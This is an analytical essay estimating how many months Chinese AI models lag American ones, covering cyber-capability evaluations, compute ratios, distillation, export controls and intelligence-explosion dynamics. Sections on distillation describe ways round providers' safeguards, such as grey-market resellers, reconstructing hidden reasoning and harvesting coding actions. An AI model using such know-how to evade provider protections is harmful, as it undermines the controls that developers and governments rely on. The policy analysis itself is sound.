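UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and published the results a week after the model's release, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable American models did so six and seven times.

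The two institutes also gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser and asked it to exploit them. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The best American models achieved this on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

The institutes did not convert these scores into months, but Chris McGuire did in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). He estimated from their results that Kimi K3 was about six months behind at hacking, and he put China's overall lag at six to eight months. McGuire wants to cut Chinese companies off from American computing power, but Zvi gave a similar estimate of at least four months, with a median guess of six.

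These tests provide little evidence about Kimi K3's other abilities, which could be closer to the frontier. The tests were preliminary, and Moonshot's hosting limited what the institutes could run, so they based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability only on the 41 browser flaws.

Voters on Arena could have preferred Kimi K3's work even if the model was half a year behind. Front-end coding produces the visible part of a website or app, which a voter can judge by looking at it. Few people can tell from a quick comparison which of two models would break further into a company's network. Voters can also easily miss some weaknesses. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a widely used set of benchmarks, scored Kimi K3 13 points higher than Kimi K2.6. But on a test of factual knowledge, K3's hallucination rate (roughly, how often a model makes up an answer when it doesn't know one)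 was 51%, up from 39% for K2.6.

### How a gap of 3% can also be a gap of six months

Some claims that China has nearly caught up express the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese models were 6% behind in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October.

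A gap of a few percent is compatible with Epoch's estimates, because six months of progress adds only about 5% to the score. In early 2026, the best open and closed models were 8 points apart. That was 5% of the best score at the time, about 159, and equal to about half a year of progress by the earlier conversion.

Percentages also depend on where a scale starts, which is usually arbitrary. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 37% behind GPT-5.5. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the latest scores on Artificial Analysis' index as 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is a gap of 28%, less than two months after China Daily gave a gap of 3%. China lost some ground because American companies had released better models, but the gap also grew because Artificial Analysis had recently added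 tests on which Chinese models do worse.

Estimates in months also have this problem because they depend on the tests. SPAR found that the measured gap varied nearly fivefold with the metric. But a gap in months at least means the same thing on every scale, and it is what matters for who automates AI research first.

### The estimates side by side

Earlier estimates put China only three to ten months behind. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) estimated three to six months in May 2025, based on public ratings like Arena's. UK AISI's tests of models from the same year found a gap of six to ten months, but covered only hacking. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks cited six to nine months when arguing against delay. Its own estimate, based on dozens of tests, is six and a half months.

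| Lag | Period or date | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | May 2025 | Chinese and American models on public ratings | Recorded Future |
| 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | 2023 to December 2025 | Best model from each country, many benchmarks | Epoch AI |
| 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule | January to May 2026 | Best open and best closed model, many benchmarks | Epoch AI |
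| 8 months | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, public and private tests | CAISI |
| 6 months overall, 4 at hacking | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, public and private tests | CAISI |
| 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | UK AISI |
| At least 4 months, probably 6 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, one writer's judgement | Zvi |
| 6 to 8 months | July 2026 | China overall, one analyst's judgement | Council on Foreign Relations |
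| 6 to 9 months | Not given | Sacks's figure for the American lead | 80,000 Hours |
| 6 to 7 months | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5 | Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware |

The estimates agree more closely than the public debate suggests. Qian observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, while people kept describing China as catching up. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates aren't independent. Many use the same public benchmarks, and some commentators probably started from Epoch's average.

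The lag between public releases in 2026 seems best estimated at six to eight months. The four-month figures come from hacking tests or from Epoch's generous rule for what counts as catching up, and the eight-month figure comes from a set of tests that includes private ones. By late November the lag may have been near eight months. Tom's Hardware reports that it could reach nine, because Chinese companies have lost access to some rented chips and American companies have made distillation harder.

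All these figures are for the actual lead, including the effect of copying. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies could not copy from American ones.

### The models that outsiders can't test

Nearly every estimate in the table uses release dates, but a company can use a model for its own research as soon as the model is finished.

Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in April. A Chinese laboratory finishes an equally good one in September and releases it in October. The public lag is six months, but the Chinese laboratory finished eight months later. In general:

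lead in finished models = lead in released models + American delay − Chinese delay

ChinaTalk allows about two months for the difference, which would turn a public lead of six or seven months into a real one of eight or nine. The two-month figure is a personal estimate, and the difference will vary from model to model. Epoch also says its figures for open and closed models may understate the true gap, partly because of unreleased models.

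The reaction to Kimi K3 shows how the delay can mislead people. In July, they were comparing a brand-new Chinese model with American models whose replacements were already in development. Axios declared the lead gone, but also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

The public lag will become a worse guide if the delays before release change. If American companies spent three more months testing each model before release, and Chinese companies didn't change their testing time, the public lag would shrink by about three months. But the American companies could still use the models for their own research during those months, so their lead in automating research might not shrink at all.

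### The gap that no one has measured

None of these estimates measures how far behind Chinese companies are in automated AI research. Measuring that would require Chinese figures comparable to those Anthropic and OpenAI have published, and no Chinese company has published any.

Coding scores are the nearest substitute, and they conflict. ChinaTalk describes agentic coding, or programming by AI agents, as the area where China is closest to the United States, and Bloomberg Intelligence noted that GLM-5.2 had reached the top of a public global ranking for it. But GLM-5.2 was well behind on PortBench, a private coding test. A Chinese company could have AI programmers almost as good as Anthropic's if the public ranking is right, but if PortBench is right, the lag is at least as long in coding as in other skills. PortBench is the better evidence because companies can't tune their models to it,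 but it covers only one narrow kind of programming.

In UK AISI's hacking tests, both of the Chinese models were further behind on long simulated attacks than on short tasks. Research projects are also long, so Chinese companies could be further behind at automating them than an average benchmark score suggests. This is a guess, since UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these tests.

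The estimates also compare countries, whereas automated research would happen inside a company. The strongest Chinese model came from Moonshot in November 2025, when CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then from DeepSeek in April 2026, Zhipu in June and Moonshot again in July. A lag measured from the best Chinese model on each date is shorter than the lag of any one Chinese company over the whole period. The American lead has also passed between companies, in this case OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. So the gap between the first American company to automate its research and the first Chinese one could be several months longer or shorter than the gap between the two countries' best models.

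CAISI can download the weights of most leading Chinese models, so it could give them AI research tasks on its own computers and compare them with American models of different ages. That would show how good the models are at research, but not how many copies a Chinese company can run or how well its researchers use them.

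## What keeps the gap at its present size

ChinaTalk, citing IFP, reports that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Yet American models are only six to eight months ahead. Either compute matters less than most people in the field think, or Chinese companies are making up for their shortage in some other way.

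How easily the gap could change depends on what keeps it small. If the cause is copying, American companies could widen the gap by making copying harder. That would do much less if the cause is Chinese engineers getting more out of each chip.

### How a compute advantage becomes a lead in months

Companies improve their models partly by using more compute and partly by finding methods that need less of it. Effective compute is a company's compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If a company has five times as much compute as a year ago, and its methods have become three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 15-fold.

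Suppose that American and Chinese laboratories have equally good methods, grow equally fast and never learn from each other. The American laboratories simply have more compute. Their lead is then the time that the Chinese laboratories need to grow to where the American ones are now:

lead in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the ratio is 16 and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the lead is ln 16 ÷ ln 15, or 2.77 ÷ 2.71 years, which is about 12 months. With the same ratio, the lead is about 21 months if effective compute grows fivefold a year and about 10 months if it grows 30-fold. These growth rates are illustrative.

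The lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so extra chips lengthen it slowly. At 13-fold growth, doubling the ratio adds a little over three months to the lead, whether the ratio goes from 2 to 4 or from 50 to 100. To double the lead, American companies would have to square the ratio, for example from 16 to 256.

The ratio is also uncertain. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about 5. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), an IFP report, puts the ratio at about 10. 80,000 Hours says that the US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, although China uses much more than it makes. The table converts each ratio into months at 13-fold annual growth, the rate at which a ratio of 16 gives 13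 months.

| Compute ratio | What it compares | Lead by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | High-end AI compute in each country (Just Security) | 8 months |
| 10 | Compute that each country can use (Fist and colleagues) | 11 months |
| 16 | Compute that the leading laboratories can use (ChinaTalk) | 13 months |
| 50 | AI compute that each country makes (80,000 Hours) | 18 months |

A compute ratio of 5 leaves little to explain, because compute alone would give a lead of about eight months. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* starts from a ratio of 5 but forecasts a lead of only three to six months. It notes that both countries divide their chips among many AI companies and other uses.

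The gap depends mostly on how much compute the best laboratory in each country can use for research. American companies have far more customers and need chips to serve them. If American companies used half their compute for research and Chinese companies used three quarters, a 16 to 1 American advantage in total compute would shrink to about 11 to 1 in research compute, and the lead would fall from 13 months to 11.

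### What the lead would be without copying

The counterfactual lead is how far ahead American laboratories would be if Chinese ones could not learn or copy from them. According to ChinaTalk, IFP first used the past relationship between compute and capability to convert the 16-fold advantage into a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China. That leaves China about 6.5 months behind, close to what Epoch AI and others have measured.

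Under the formula, halving the lead has the same effect as reducing the compute ratio from 16 to its square root, 4. So distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would, which is how 80,000 Hours describes it.

The close match with the measured gap is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk calls the evidence on distillation scarce, and anyone choosing between plausible values for its effect already knows roughly what the answer should be. DeepSeek's experiments were also much easier than copying a rival. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that in one experiment, a small model trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test. But DeepSeek was copying its own model and could see all of its reasoning. A company copying Claude to build a model nearly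 as good has neither advantage.

Fist and colleagues get a similar result from different numbers. They put the current lead at about eight months and write that countering distillation could add about seven more, for a total of 15. But they start from a compute ratio of 10, not 16, which would produce a 15-month lead if effective compute grew only about sixfold a year, half the rate that IFP's other estimate implies. The seven months come from what they call a US industry estimate, and American AI companies have a reason to prefer a high figure because they want the government's help against distillation.

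Hindustan Times quotes a lower range from Saif Khan, who co-wrote the report. He thinks the gap, which the article currently puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk argues that IFP's figure of 6.5 months is too low because distillation is only one part of drafting.

A counterfactual lead of about 13 months is a reasonable guess, but anything from eight to 15 months would fit the evidence. Anthropic claims that the US could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by also closing the gaps in export controls.

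Even perfect defences would not produce a 13-month lead right away. Chinese companies would keep the models they already have, and the lag cannot grow by more than one month per month, even if Chinese progress stops completely. The lag would therefore need at least six and a half months to grow from 6.5 months to 13. If Chinese companies continued at half the American pace, it would need 13 months. An American company that crossed the threshold in late 2027 would have a 13-month lead only if copying had stopped, or nearly stopped, by about the end of 2026.

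### How much Chinese laboratories distil

Distillation saves a follower the most expensive part of training. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model a goal, such as solving a hard maths problem, and has it try different approaches until one works. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on this and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A Chinese company can skip many of the failed attempts by getting solutions from the finished American model.

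Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, still requires chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much compute it has for training. Fist and colleagues add that a model much smaller than the one it copies benefits less. So export controls on chips also limit what Chinese companies gain from distillation.

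Most of the public evidence about the scale of distillation comes from Anthropic. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and focused on agentic coding. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, which targeted software engineering and long tasks, and reports that Xiaomi harvested its customers' coding sessions.

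These are Anthropic's own counts of what it judged to be distillation. The big rise since February could partly reflect better detection. China's government denies that its companies extract capabilities from American models, according to the Associated Press's *China Closes the Technology Gap With the US* (2026), and several of the laboratories deny it too.

But some of the evidence comes from China. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that explain how developers distil leading models, including without permission. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, which suggests that some of its engineers wanted to do so. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying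 Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and would make overtaking hard.

It is harder to say how much this copying helps. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the three campaigns from February "very mixed", although the companies may also have used Claude in untracked ways. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation doesn't fully explain how Chinese companies built world-class models. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before imposing new restrictions.

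Counting messages could also understate the effect. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, points out that once one Chinese company has distilled an American model, others can freely distil from that company's model. A single successful campaign could therefore help the whole Chinese industry, including companies that have never sent Claude a message.

### Other ways to follow

Chinese companies would still benefit from coming second even if distillation stopped. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists other benefits: smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, researchers who return from the US, and the help Chinese developers get from using American models in their work.

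Training environments are practice tasks for reinforcement learning, such as a broken program that the model has to repair. ChinaTalk explains that the leading laboratories pay a premium for the newest ones, and the sellers often offer them to everyone else for much less some months later. If a follower can buy the same environments at a tenth of the price, it can get the same training and spend the savings elsewhere.

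Ideas spread even faster than data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how researchers gossip, change jobs and work out a rival's methods from the little it has published. Learning that something is possible also helps, because a laboratory can then work on it without worrying that the effort will be wasted. A small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other laboratories released their own.

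All of this would continue even if American companies blocked every suspicious account. American companies also learn from each other and from open Chinese models, but the leader has fewer ideas to gain from its followers than they do from it.

Theft of weights would have a far greater effect than any of these. A stolen copy has all of a model's abilities immediately, while distillation gives a follower only some of them after months of work. Fist and colleagues think well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal American weights and the companies cannot prevent it. They expect foreign governments to make stealing weights a priority if an American company trains a model that can fully automate AI research, because a thief could use that model to train others.

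Someone who stole an American model would still need chips to run many copies of it, so the American advantage in compute would survive. But a single theft could erase the lead in models just when it mattered most. No estimate of the counterfactual lead accounts for this, because the estimates describe a steady process and a theft would be sudden.

### Whether the new defences will hold

In 2026, American companies began to take distillation much more seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to flag suspicious requests. They moved to close an exploit, found in August, that let Chinese companies see the hidden reasoning. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about distillation campaigns, and ASIS International reports that the White House plans to share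 what it knows with companies too.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's measures might cost it about 5% to 7% of its revenue, so it presumably expects them to do some good.

A 90% cut from 180 million messages would still leave 18 million, more than Anthropic reported in February. Even a 99% cut would leave 1.8 million, more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used in its experiment. Copying a frontier model takes far more data than that, and messages without the hidden reasoning are less useful, but cutting the data by 99% does not necessarily cut the benefit by 99%. Anthropic can also count only the distillation it detects, so the defences would look more successful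 if a company got better at disguising its requests.

Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Chinese users can already buy access to Claude through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that route requests through other countries. Some also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data, according to ChinaTalk. Blocking the resellers is difficult because many of their customers are ordinary users who want help with their work.

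Hiding the reasoning may not be enough either. ChinaTalk describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Models trained on these reconstructions improved dramatically. The paper *The Distillation Game* also concludes that strong distillation "remains difficult to stop", and recommends testing defences against copiers who adapt to them.

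The defences are probably weakest in coding. When Claude works on a program, it edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer, so the customer sees each action even if Anthropic hides the reasoning. A Chinese company can run the code to check whether it works, then train its own model on the successful actions. The defences could therefore widen the gap on most benchmarks but leave it much the same in coding, the ability that automated AI research uses most.

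### Whether Chinese laboratories get more from each chip

A different explanation for the small gap is that Chinese companies have learned to use compute more efficiently. If compute alone would put them 13 months behind, their methods would have to be about four times as efficient as American ones to cut that to 6.5 months.

AI Under Heaven says that Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on making models more efficient. DeepSeek is the best evidence for this. It claimed that the model that made it famous in January 2025 cost $6 million to train, when American companies were spending tens of millions on theirs. It also invented Multi-head Latent Attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. A shortage of chips gives Chinese laboratories a strong reason to pursue efficiency. They have plenty of talent for the work, since most of the world's leading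 AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours.

ChinaTalk doubts that laboratories with less compute will find better methods faster, and cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect it. American laboratories have more chips, so they can test more ideas. Efficient Chinese methods also spread to American companies. If both sides use a method that doubles efficiency, the ratio between them stays the same. To keep a fourfold advantage, Chinese companies would have to keep finding new methods faster than American companies adopted the old ones.

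Low training costs don't show whether a company made its own advances or copied them, because copying also keeps costs low. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* claims that distillation saves DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research costs. This outside estimate has a very wide range, but even the low end is far more than $6 million.

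Efficiency probably explains some of the gap, and copying probably explains more. If the new defences hold and Chinese models are still six months behind in late 2027, Chinese companies depended on distillation less than IFP thinks. This test will be imperfect, though, because Washington has also begun to cut off their access to rented chips.

### Where China gets its chips

Fist and colleagues estimate that the US can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but can use only ten times as much. China's use of American chips accounts for much of the difference between the two ratios. 80,000 Hours expects those chips to provide about two thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027.

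China produces few AI chips of its own because it lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines and enough high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines, and the US and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. China can't make enough of the memory itself, and US rules have barred companies from selling it to China since December 2024. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. The rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

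Chinese companies have several ways to get American chips:

- **Buying them legally.** In January 2026, the US approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off, to protect its own chip industry. Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, a product for games and design that falls just under the export limits.
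- **Smuggling.** One network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. The smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.
- **Renting.** US rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but the companies could legally use the same chips in data centres abroad. This is the largest source, and most of the rented chips are in Malaysia and Singapore.

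Renting chips abroad can be simple. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so each brought a suitcase with 15 hard drives. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House has said that Moonshot used American chips in Thailand and data taken from American laboratories to train Kimi K3.

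Foundries such as TSMC and Samsung, which make chips that other companies design, may also be producing AI chips for Chinese buyers who use firms in third countries to hide their identity. Fist and colleagues raise this possibility and accuse the US government of choosing not to enforce its rules against it.

Enforcement seems to work when governments try it. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export them, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. That made it harder to bring chips into China, but Chinese companies could still rent chips located abroad.

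The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu has postponed releases because it lost access to advanced chips, and that data centres in the region now have spare computing power. Zhipu apparently could not replace those chips quickly from Chinese suppliers.

Under the formula, raising the American advantage from 10 to 100 would add about 11 months to the lead. Fist and colleagues expect only "several months" from tighter controls, although they think all their policies together could extend the lead to over two years in the best case. The ratio would also take years to change, because China would keep the chips it already has.

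### Whether export controls help China's chipmakers

Some critics think the export controls will eventually backfire, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which then has the money and customers to improve its chips. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, says his company lost its Chinese market because of the controls. He wants to sell China more chips so that Chinese developers keep using American technology. He would benefit from those sales, but his argument may still be right.

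DeepSeek provides some support for this view. It is adopting Huawei's Ascend chips and rewriting its software to run without CUDA, the Nvidia system that most AI developers use. The work is slow and expensive, but once it is finished, DeepSeek will have much less reason to return to Nvidia, and other Chinese companies can follow at lower cost.

But the H200 decision suggests that selling more chips would not prevent this. When Washington allowed the sales, Beijing discouraged its companies from buying. The Chinese government wants a domestic chip industry whether or not America will sell to China.

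Huawei's main problem is also supply, not demand. Even with more orders, it couldn't get memory that China doesn't make or machines that ASML can't sell it. Although DeepSeek V4 was closely integrated with Huawei's chips, DeepSeek still had too little compute to serve many customers.

AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. But it also notes that these companies spent only about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. At 13-fold growth, paying 60% more sets a company back about two months, while having a quarter of the budget sets it back more than six. The two effects are hard to separate, because some Chinese companies would have spent more if they had been able to buy the chips they wanted.

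If somebody crosses the threshold in 2027, the controls will have had little time to encourage the growth of a rival to Nvidia, and the shortage they cause will matter more. By 2032, China could have its own supply of fast memory and better chipmaking machines, partly because the controls made them worth developing. Fist and colleagues want to delay that by closing the remaining gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, since even China's limited production has relied on American and allied machines.

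## Whether self-accelerating research widens or closes the gap

The size of the lead depends on chips and copying as long as people direct AI research. Once AI systems do the research themselves, it also depends on how fast those systems can build better successors.

### Whether each improvement comes sooner than the last

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. Progress would then have to come from software, by which they mean everything except the chips: algorithms, training methods, data and the programs around a model.

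Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

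The dividing line is a doubling that takes exactly twice as much research as the one before. Eth and Davidson express this with a number *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each software doubling then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, with twice as many researchers to do it, so:

length of the next doubling ÷ length of this one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

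If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and if *r* is 0.7, each takes 35% more. Both new abilities and efficiency gains count. An improvement is a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

### A follower six months behind

Suppose an American laboratory starts this loop at month 0 and a Chinese laboratory starts it at month 6. They have equally good software when they start and the same number of chips, and neither learns from the other. The first doubling takes each four months. The table shows how many times better the American laboratory's software is on each date.

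| Length of each doubling | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the last | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Same as the last | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 times the last | 3.0 | 5.7 | 74 |

The Chinese laboratory repeats everything the American one did six months earlier, so the ratio between their software always equals the American laboratory's improvement over the last six months. If every doubling takes four months, the American software improves by 1.5 doublings in that time and is 2^1.5, or 2.8, times better. If doublings speed up, the American laboratory has made 10.3 of them by month 18 and the Chinese laboratory 4.1. The difference of 6.2 doublings makes the American software 74 times better.

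The calendar lead is six months in every row. Even in the bottom row, the Chinese laboratory reaches the American laboratory's month-18 level at month 24. Forecasts that the gap will explode and forecasts that China will stay six months behind can therefore both be right. Which measure matters depends on what the leader can do with a large advantage that lasts six months.

It is hard to say how much better "74 times" would be in practice. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* estimates that improving AI by one GPT generation has in recent years taken about 1,000 times as much effective compute. By that rough measure, 74 times is about six tenths of a generation, which would be a large advantage but not obviously enough to dominate a nuclear power.

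The size of the gap depends on how fast the loop runs as well as on whether it accelerates. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and guess that it might double every month or two once AI researchers greatly outnumber human ones. If the doubling time held constant at one month, a six-month lead would make the leader's software 64 times as efficient. A large one-off jump in pace could therefore widen the gap in capability almost as much as the accelerating loop in the table does by month 18.

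### What past research says about returns

In the example, *r* is about 1.5 in the accelerating case and about 0.76 in the slowing case. Eth and Davidson collect Epoch AI's estimates of *r* for several kinds of software, and the table converts them into the length of the next doubling.

| Kind of software | Estimate of *r* | Next doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 times as long |
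| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 0.61 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to today's AI, and its estimate of *r* is very close to the accelerating case. But the plausible range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so it includes the slowing case too. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. This is partly because they adjust upwards for improvements made after the main training run and for new abilities, and they think each adjustment could as much as double *r*.

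The upward adjustments are reasonable but rough, and the data behind them has problems. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, which misses changes in how good the researchers were. It also measured how much computing power it took to train an image recognition system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much it takes to run a finished system. Most importantly, the supply of computing power was growing fast throughout. If the extra chips produced much of the progress, AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips would achieve less than these figures suggest.

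The evidence therefore favours acceleration somewhat, but a fizzle would not be surprising. Progress can also be fast at first even if it later fizzles. With an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, the leader would be ahead by a factor of about 14 when an otherwise identical follower started six months later. A year after that, it would be ahead by a factor of only about two.

### When the follower has fewer chips

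Chinese laboratories have far fewer chips than American ones. Before the threshold, the lead grows only with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so this gap matters less than its size suggests. After the threshold, the researchers are AI systems that run on chips, so a laboratory with fewer chips has fewer researchers.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a standard economic model in which the speed of research is proportional to research labour raised to a power λ. λ is at most 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A company with a sixteenth of its rival's compute improves its software a quarter as fast if λ is 0.5, and half as fast if λ is 0.25.

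In the milder case, if the Chinese laboratory works half as fast as the American one, the calendar lead grows from six months to 18 by the time the Chinese laboratory reaches the American laboratory's month-12 level. The Chinese laboratory starts six months later and takes 24 months to do what the American laboratory did in 12, so it reaches that level at month 30. In the accelerating case, the American software is about 420 times better than the Chinese software by month 18, compared with 74 times when both sides have the same number of chips.

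The slowing case changes even more. With equal chips, the American advantage shrinks towards nothing, because a six-month head start matters less as doublings get longer. If the Chinese laboratory has fewer chips and works at half the speed, it falls further behind, and the ratio rises towards 8.6. For a policymaker who wants a lasting lead, having more chips is therefore safer to rely on than a head start, because more chips help whether or not research accelerates.

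AI systems doing research would also have to wait for chips to run their experiments, as human researchers do. Eth and Davidson think these systems could find ways around this. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI systems could also catch more mistakes before running an experiment, or work on methods that need little compute.

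But if experiments are informative only when they are nearly as large as the best models, they will grow with the models, and the savings from efficiency will disappear. That would slow down both laboratories and make an intelligence explosion less likely. It would not help the follower catch up, because the follower also has fewer chips for experiments.

### Why the acceleration has to end

If each doubling took 0.8 times as long as the last, the leader would complete infinitely many doublings by month 20. Nobody in this debate expects that, so doubling times must stop shrinking at this rate before then, and how they stop affects the lead.

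Self-accelerating research is limited by the time laboratories need to design, train and test each new model before it can help build the next. Forethought shows that growth cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless this time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which seems very unlikely. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each new model brought a bigger improvement than the last. But if slow training kept each doubling from taking less than two months, the leader in the example would settle at eight times ahead, because it would double three times in any six months.

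There may also be a ceiling on how good software can get on a given set of chips. Suppose software can become at most 1,000 times better than it was when the laboratories started. In the accelerating case with equal chips, the leader reaches this ceiling just before month 18, when its software is about 62 times better than the follower's. The follower reaches it just before month 24, drawing level. So even a true intelligence explosion could produce an advantage that is enormous for a few months and then disappears.

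Eth and Davidson accept that *r* must fall to zero at the physical limits, but see no reason for those limits to be just above the level at which AI can automate research. Developers already train their largest models with far more computation than a human brain seems to use in growing up, which suggests that methods could improve a lot. Higher limits would give the leader a larger advantage, but no more than six months at the top against a follower with equal chips.

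### When the follower learns from the leader

The example also assumed, unrealistically, that neither side copies the other. There is a good argument that self-improvement makes copying more attractive. If a company uses each model to build a better one, a follower that gets hold of the latest model can use it to build the next, without spending the money to develop the earlier ones.

The strength of this objection depends on how long copying takes. Suppose that by copying, the Chinese laboratory can always reach the level the American laboratory had three months earlier. The gap is then the American laboratory's last three months of progress. In the accelerating case with equal chips, this reduces the gap at month 18 from a factor of 74 to a factor of 17. If copying took one month, the gap would be a factor of 3.5.

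Copying helps followers a great deal, but if they stay a fixed time behind, the gap in capability grows as the leader's research speeds up. To keep it from growing, they would have to shorten the delay in proportion to the leader's speedup. AI could help them do this, for instance by working out how a new model was made, but they would still need time to collect the leader's outputs and train a model on them.

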